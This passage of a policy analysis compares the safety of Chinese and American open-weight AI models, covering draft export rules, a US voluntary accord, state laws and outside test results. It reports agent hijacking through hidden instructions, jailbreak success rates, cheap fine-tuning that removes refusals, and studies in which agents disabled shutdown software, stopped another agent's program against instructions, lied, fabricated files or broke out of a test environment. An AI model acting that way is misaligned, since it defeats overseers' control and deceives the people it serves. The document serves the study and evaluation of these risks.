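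The outright bans in the draft could matter more for safety. They cover AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. AI that helps people find software flaws, which defenders need too, would only require a licence. It's unclear how officials would apply the ban to a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the entries also refer to use against sensitive systems, such as critical infrastructure and defence. Officials could read the ban as covering only purpose-built attack tools, but if they read it broadly, China would have a legal limit on how capable an open-weight model can be at hacking, which the US does not have.

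Whichever reading prevails, registration is not a safety review. The form covers the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade, among other things. It makes sense for a trade ministry to collect these details, but an official couldn't use them to determine whether a model's safeguards work.

### The American rules

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 concerns voluntary testing of AI models, so a developer can still publish weights without submitting them to the government first.

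On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking by the models. Each also promised an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense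 to codify these steps" in law later (accord text in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

All six signatories except Anthropic have published open-weight models. Amazon, which released the strongest American one two months later, did not sign, and neither did Ai2. The outside audit is probably the most useful promise for open models, because an auditor can check before release whether the company tested the weights properly. Monitoring during deployment works only on copies that the company hosts. The accord concerns frontier models, and a company could reasonably argue that Gemma or gpt-oss is not a frontier model.

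California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, including their assessments of catastrophic risk, and notify the state of serious incidents. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so an open release above the threshold requires a report. But the duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased ones, and the law doesn't prohibit a company from releasing its weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

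The compute threshold excludes most open-weight developers. No Chinese model released by October 20, 2026 had reached it, according to estimates that ChinaTalk cites, and Olmo is far too small. Amazon has more than enough revenue to qualify, so its duties for Ergo depend on how much compute it used to train the model. China's draft contains the same figure, but its parameter and ranking conditions make it much broader, so it would cover several open-weight models that the American laws do not. However, it would require a licence, whereas California requires a published account of the risks.

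### Chinese safety institutions

China has no single equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the nearest in name. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is a network of existing organisations and represents them abroad.

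In a report from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the Asia Society, writes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be China's most technically capable evaluator (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). The laboratory trains large models itself, so its staff know how training choices affect safety, and its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba before release, or that a bad result would affect the regulator's decision. The laboratory's own models also compete with those it would evaluate.

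Concordia AI, a private organisation, has even less formal power. It publishes its test results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It can test open-weight models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them, but only once it is too late to prevent their release.

The United States has the same lack of authority, since CAISI also depends largely on companies' cooperation. Unlike the United States, though, China has a regulator, the CAC, that can keep a chatbot off the domestic market. The CAC uses that power mainly to control content. If it required the Shanghai laboratory's tests as part of its assessment, China would have a fairly strong system for hosted models, but it would still need a separate rule for weights released only abroad.

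### What people said in Shanghai

Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the conference report, spoke with people from Chinese labs and contacts close to the regulators. His impression was that the labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. The contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Graylin found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and almost none to loss of control among the labs, though some safety institutes are taking it more seriously.

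Triolo attended the same conference and was more optimistic. He thought Chinese thinking on safety had developed a lot in a year, and called President Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Triolo paid more attention to institutes and panels and Graylin to labs and regulators.

Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to or their labs, or say how many people "several" means, so nobody else can check the quotations. But Chinese employees may be unwilling to criticise their company or government under their own names. A developer's admission that his lab does only what the rules require is fairly credible, because it doesn't flatter his employer. When the same developer says that American chip controls make his lab less safe, he is also arguing for looser controls, which his employer badly wants.

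Lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights, although Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that Beijing was considering export restrictions. Graylin suggested that the labs might not have been told, that the government might be divided, or that the restriction might be narrower than a ban on open weights. The October draft best fits the last explanation. The commerce ministry also said it had consulted major companies beforehand, so some labs must have learned of the plan, though perhaps only after the conference.

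The claim about compliance has held up less well. Within a month of the conference, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work, and Moonshot later removed cyber material from its training data. No published rule required either step. Graylin's account probably describes the usual attitude in July 2026 fairly, but a lab may still do more than the rules require when its own model worries it.

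### Do chip limits starve safety testing?

Several of the people Graylin met argued that if the US really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips, because labs that are short of computing power cut corners on testing. The shortage is real. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July, and chips used for testing can't serve customers. But the argument depends on how much computing power the tests need.

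By a rough estimate, running ExploitGym, the set of 869 hacking tasks on which Z.ai tested GLM-5.3, would take less than 0.01% as much computing as the largest Chinese training runs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. Alibaba's largest open model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, uses about 95 billion parameters at a time (the "A95B" in its name), so it needs about 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 10 million tokens per task, a generous allowance for six hours of work, the whole test would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵. Chips work less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training, but even if this made the test's share twenty times larger, it would be under 0.2%.

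The labs also already run large tests when the results help sell a model, as DeepSeek did with its cybersecurity benchmarks. DeepSeek could have set danger thresholds for the same scores with almost no extra work.

The argument is stronger for other kinds of safety work. Moonshot trained a second version of Kimi K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of its cyber restrictions, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible. Both methods use far more computing than running a set of test questions. Chip limits may also hurt independent testers more than the labs, because a university needs very expensive hardware to examine a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on its own machines. But a biology test that compares novices working with and without a model mainly needs laboratories, volunteers and experts, which chip controls don't affect.

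Chip scarcity seems a poor excuse for publishing no dangerous-capability tests, though a better one for running few experiments that need a lot of compute. A lab with more chips also might not use them for safety work. Google has plenty of chips, but its Gemma 3 report has only a short safety section.

### Why Beijing allows open releases, and what might change that

The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He also sees benefits for the government. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, and may create goodwill and bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut the high prices of American firms, whose government restricts China's access to chips. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and also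 contributed to the conference report, thinks China's commitment to openness does not depend only on current business conditions, and that its leaders see openness as a long-term way to spread AI and share in the gains.

In his speech at the conference, Xi supported openness but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster reads this as a tension that Beijing hasn't resolved. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests the government may eventually set different rules for different tiers of open-weight model.

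Webster doubts that fear of dissent will end open releases, though foreign commentators often expect it to. Someone who wanted to organise a revolt with an uncensored model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor their posts. Most people also can't afford to run the best models privately.

He thinks a cyber threat is a more plausible trigger. Criminals could use a Chinese model to damage Chinese infrastructure, and if such a model caused a disaster abroad, China might be blamed as it was over Covid. But he doesn't expect officials to act on a benchmark score alone, because China was vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies before these models existed, and an attacker also needs skilled people and a lot of computing power. Officials would be more likely to act if a release gave a dangerous group something it really lacked.

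A demonstration that a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also prompt China's leaders to act, but they could still choose a milder response, such as requiring companies to remove certain material from training data. Webster adds that watching how the US responds to an incident might give Chinese officials confidence to continue open releases with targeted precautions.

The October draft, which came out two months after Webster's article, fits his account fairly well. It bans malicious code and, in a separate section on biology, certain methods of modifying pathogens. Ordinary open releases can continue with little more than paperwork. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Those models are closed. If a Chinese lab built an equally capable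 model and wanted to publish the weights, officials would have to decide how broadly to read the ban on AI that writes malicious code.

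## What outside testers found

Chinese developers publish so few safety results that outsiders supply most of the evidence on how their models behave. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models it reviewed, which nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of the 31 had results published by launch day. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count can't show which country's companies disclose more.

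Most outside tests concern misuse. They measure whether a model will help someone do harm and how much effort it takes to get that help. Fewer tests examine what models running as agents do without being asked.

### DeepSeek and gpt-oss

On September 30, 2025, the US testing body CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

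CAISI tested the models for agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but agents running on it still followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. NIST's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the ratio could mean 12% against 1% or 84% against 7%.

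CAISI also tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models.

The most informative American model here is gpt-oss, because it is the only one of the four with public weights. NIST reports a single combined figure for the American models, with none for gpt-oss alone. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test, though, TechRepublic's range means that it complied at most 12% of the time, which would be far less often than DeepSeek, whose weights are also public. Lack of skill wouldn't explain the gap, because gpt-oss scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on two tests of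 hacking ability (42.2 to 36.7 on CVE-Bench and 49.5 to 40.0 on Cybench), according to figures that CAISI published that December. So open weights don't by themselves make a model easy to jailbreak, at least until somebody alters them. The hijacking result is weaker evidence on this point, since NIST compared DeepSeek with "frontier" American models and may have left gpt-oss out of that group.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, another American open-weight model, seems to have been weaker. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a secondary account of a research benchmark, reports that attacks on Maverick almost never worked when testers asked directly, but worked about 30% of the time when they used jailbreaks. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as badly, while Anthropic's Claude models resisted nearly every attempt. These rates come from a different set of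 attacks, so they aren't comparable with DeepSeek's 94%. But they suggest that American models vary a lot in how well they resist jailbreaks, whether or not their weights are public.

DeepSeek's later models were still easy to jailbreak in the spring of 2026. *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so any filters on the company's hosted service did not stop the attacks.

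### GLM-5.2 and the effect of wording

CAISI finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after its release, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam design. Each model gets a capability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The method assumes that a model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it has an even chance when the two scores are equal. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability alone was about level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

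The results on safeguards were mixed. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both rounds. When it did answer a jailbroken request, the answer was often less detailed than its answer to the plain version.

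CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test that Carnegie Mellon researchers developed. In each task, the model receives a version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. It then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The tasks can run to 300 messages, and GLM-5.2 never refused. It clearly does not refuse this kind of work often, though ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all ten.

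The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts to the stated motive. It refuses a request that mentions breaking into a hospital, but not a technical task with no stated victim. This makes the safeguard rather weak, because an attacker can leave out the motive. Developers can't easily fix this by refusing all exploit work, since security staff also build exploits for known flaws to find out how serious they are. That month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to prevent offensive cyber work.

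The danger depends on skill as well as willingness, and GLM-5.2 was considerably less skilled than the best closed models. On ExploitBench as a whole, which scores models on how far they get towards full control of the software, it earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A wrong answer can therefore score as well as a correct one, so the test doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

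GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI built a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, with four tasks for the attacker. From 31 publicly known attacks, it picked the most effective for each combination in a trial round and used it in the real test. None of the selected attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

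The second method, in which testers tailor attacks to one model, is much closer to what a determined attacker would do. Such attacks generally work better than those already in circulation, as NIST found in earlier experiments, and a developer may have trained its model on the known ones. CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. According to NIST, every model was hijacked at least once.

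SaferAI, which also rates companies' safety frameworks, got a worse result from the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can be used to help or harm), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

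The wording of the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. Benchmark tasks usually don't state a criminal purpose. If SaferAI's tasks didn't, its result agrees with CAISI's results on the ten exploit tasks. Seeing only CAISI's 30 malicious requests or only SaferAI's result could mislead a reader, since the first suggests that GLM-5.2 is fairly safe and the second that it has no safeguards.

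Claude's refusals would also have blocked a defender doing the same work. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Kimi K2.5

In April 2026 researchers published an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news digest, they came from the AI safety research centre Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions. They found K2.5 about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but less likely to refuse requests about dangerous materials. One of the testers also cheaply retrained the model to remove most of its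 refusals.

K2.5 also scored higher than the closed models on misaligned behaviour, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), obeying harmful instructions from whoever deployed it, and cooperating with misuse. The closed models were all American, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. But an outside filter that looks for weapons or malware would do little about sycophancy, so the difference on that measure, at least, probably comes from how the companies trained their models.

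### Agents that deceive or resist shutdown

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 in October 2026. It ran 34 evaluations of whether the model, working as an agent, would go beyond its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 versions on several, including one on blackmail, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

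When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. But in a long-running task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

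Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one study, agents competed for a fictional business contract. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, which takes its figures from the Reuters review, reports that Qwen3-Max-Preview and Kimi K2 each made false claims in 88% of sessions and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 84%, and that American models behaved similarly. Another study gave 11 Chinese and American agents broken tools and missing files, and some of them invented results or fabricated files instead of reporting the failure.

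Researchers designed many of these experiments to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often agents lie in ordinary work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies such risks, told Reuters that American labs see the same warning signs and that the Chinese models were less capable. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 did break out of a UK AISI test environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites.

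Apart from the Kimi K2.5 evaluation, the tests of agents' own conduct show much less difference between the two countries than the tests of refusals do. A possible reason is that developers can train a model fairly directly to refuse a list of forbidden topics, but no company in either country can reliably stop an agent from cutting corners when it is under pressure to finish a job.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

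Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia AI runs public benchmarks of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the results in a risk index. A model can therefore become riskier by getting more skilled, even if its safeguards stay the same.

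In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Trends differed among developers within each country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved in cyber, biology and chemistry. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI, and the biology index rose sharply for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent.

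Concordia AI also compared open-weight with closed models. The most capable models were mostly closed, but the two groups were about equally safe overall, though open-weight models scored noticeably lower on safety in biology. Weak protection was common in both groups. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of all models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

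In the headline of the May 2026 edition, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This fits fairly well with the tests of GLM-5.2's refusals and of DeepSeek's agents. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the rise. Still, a year earlier the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had found that no recent frontier model crossed the laboratory's red lines. The two Chinese organisations may use different thresholds, but the later result is much more worrying.

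### Where the model runs and who filters it

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it accessed the American models through cloud services, with the same filters the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. CAISI notes that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results.

That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether to buy access to Claude or run GLM-5.2 itself, but it is a poor way to find out which developer trains its models better, because a filter may have produced some of the American refusals. CAISI could have separated the effect of filters from the models' own behavior by running the refusal tests on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used for its capability tests, which had system-level safeguards turned off. It could also have added an American open-weight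 model, as it did in 2025, since none of the American models in the 2026 safeguard tests had open weights.

Testing one model in two settings is another way to isolate the effect of a filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, where it had a filter and step-by-step reasoning turned on, with the same model on another company's servers, where it had neither. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the filter, the reasoning or something else about the hosting.

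A hosted model can also change during a test. Fangcun began its tests of DeepSeek's service on October 4, and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on October 17, so the early runs presumably used older versions. Downloaded weights stay the same, so other testers can repeat a result more easily.

Test results can also depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. That test concerned censorship, but a model's refusals could also vary by language, and a tester who works only in English would miss the difference.

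The cleanest way to compare open models is to give them the same tests under the same conditions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) did this in November for its developers' new open models, using Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as references. Every model answered the same 88 sets of English safety questions, and one AI judge graded all the answers. However, the developers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing their own models with competitors' models, and neither reference model was American. Outside testers have had only a few days to examine Amazon's Ergo.

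Some test results may already be out of date. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 may not apply to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai worked on the newer model's safeguards before publishing its weights.

### Do government testers favour their own side?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI to sell. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and its duties include assessing "adversary" systems. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Several of the tests are private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also stops outsiders from checking them.

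The GLM-5.2 assessment is hard to explain as propaganda, though. CAISI found that the Chinese model resisted every public hijacking attack and refused most malicious cyber requests, and it listed how its own set-up might have affected the results. A comparison without American models also supports CAISI's poor opinion of DeepSeek. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek with five other Chinese models, using questions written for China. DeepSeek-V3 came second to last among the ordinary models, ahead only of ByteDance's Doubao. In the jailbreak tests, attacks on Tencent's Hunyuan succeeded just 1.9% of the time.

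Concordia AI, which has no reason to favour American companies, got jailbreak results that agree with CAISI's. For its 2025 report, it tried 31 jailbreak methods on each model and scored the defences out of 100. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80.

But the same finding shows a weakness in CAISI's comparisons. Every American model in its DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that Concordia AI found to be the best protected in the world, so the label "U.S. models" covers only the best-protected American models. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If CAISI had included those two models, the gap between the countries would probably have been smaller. National interest seems more likely to have affected the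 choice of comparison models and the press release than the measurements.

Private testers have interests too. The Anthropic Fellows Program, some of whose researchers worked on the Kimi K2.5 evaluation, belongs to a company whose closed models compete with Kimi. Fangcun said that it took no money or free computing from DeepSeek. But its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the tests had not identified problems specific to DeepSeek (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). That claim is convenient for a Beijing company discussing a national champion, although the studies that Reuters collected suggest it is largely true.

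Some claims in Congress go beyond what any of these tests measured. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and recommends building an American alternative. A developer could train a model to act badly only in response to a rare trigger, but a claim of hidden behaviour needs its own evidence. Otherwise, no test result could count in a Chinese model's favour. In one suspicious case, Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers without permission, but follow-up research suggests this was probably an accident, according to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

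## What survives when anyone can alter the weights

Most outside testers prompt a model as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model, and a little retraining usually removes its refusals. CAISI tested no altered version of GLM-5.2, so it called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A developer that works hard on refusals may therefore release a model that determined users can misuse almost as easily as a careless rival's. A careful developer has to rely mostly on what it does before release.

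### How well refusals hold

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each after the model processes a small batch of examples. Researchers who invent tamper-resistant training methods often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the best methods hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

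The cheap retraining of Kimi K2.5 provides one of the few published measurements for a Chinese model, and it supports the same conclusion. People have also published "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's R1. An attacker may not need to retrain a model to use it for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly hindered testing.

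Closed models can have the same weakness if their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten examples through OpenAI's service compromised its safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not address the underlying problem. That seems too strong, because a company that runs the service can screen the training data and close a customer's account.

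Refusals still stop casual users, and altering the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But one skilled person can share an altered copy with everyone. Customers can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### OpenAI's worst-case test

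Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

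They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

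Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its performance on hacking tasks. The original model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Every version failed the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave hints. The open models of 2026 are much better at long tasks like these.

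OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, so the study underestimates what an attacker could do with them. If anything, this exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might have got more from gpt-oss than they did.

Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, and only OpenAI reported tests of a deliberately altered model. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not mention any, and neither did the American developers Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM.

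### Each release raises the baseline

OpenAI based its decision to publish on two findings, reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The retrained model stayed below the company's danger thresholds, and another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. The second finding concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The open models in the comparison were Chinese, so OpenAI's case for releasing its own model relied partly on earlier Chinese releases.

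This reasoning is sensible for a single release. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives people of any benefits it would have had.

Comparing each new model with the best existing open model works badly over a series of releases. If every developer agreed to publish only models that score at most three points above the best open model on some test of dangerous knowledge, ten releases could raise the top score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

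Competition between the two countries makes this worse. If developers in each country measure themselves against the other country's models, the least careful developer in either country can raise the limit for all the others.

The choice of baseline also matters. Developers use different ones, including human performance and rivals' models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Moonshot's promise about the cyber frontier, for instance, could let it match a closed model without that model's monitoring. Closed developers use similar reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause in which Anthropic says it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

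A fixed threshold would prevent this drift. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should take extra precautions at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for closed ones. Z.ai helped write the paper, although three months earlier its model card for GLM-5.3 had no danger thresholds. Its next release will show whether it follows the paper's recommendation.

### Leaving the knowledge out

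A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with cyber material, so that an attacker has to train the model on the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. They tested the models on related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

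The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this biology and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then retrained them on the missing subject. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other defences. Filtering may therefore be especially useful when customers could undo a model's defences by accident while fine-tuning it.

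Running 10,000 steps costs little, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. A larger model would cost more. Alibaba's largest open model uses about 14 times as many parameters at once, so the same amount of retraining might cost roughly $700, though it would also require a cluster of expensive machines and someone able to run it.

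Getting the text needed to restore filtered knowledge may be harder than paying for the computing. The biology dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. If so, filtering mainly hinders people who lack specialist knowledge and does much less against a state laboratory.

Later experiments have given mixed results:

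- Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The filter worked, but retraining restored the lost language-modelling ability for about $80 or less in computing, even in the largest model.
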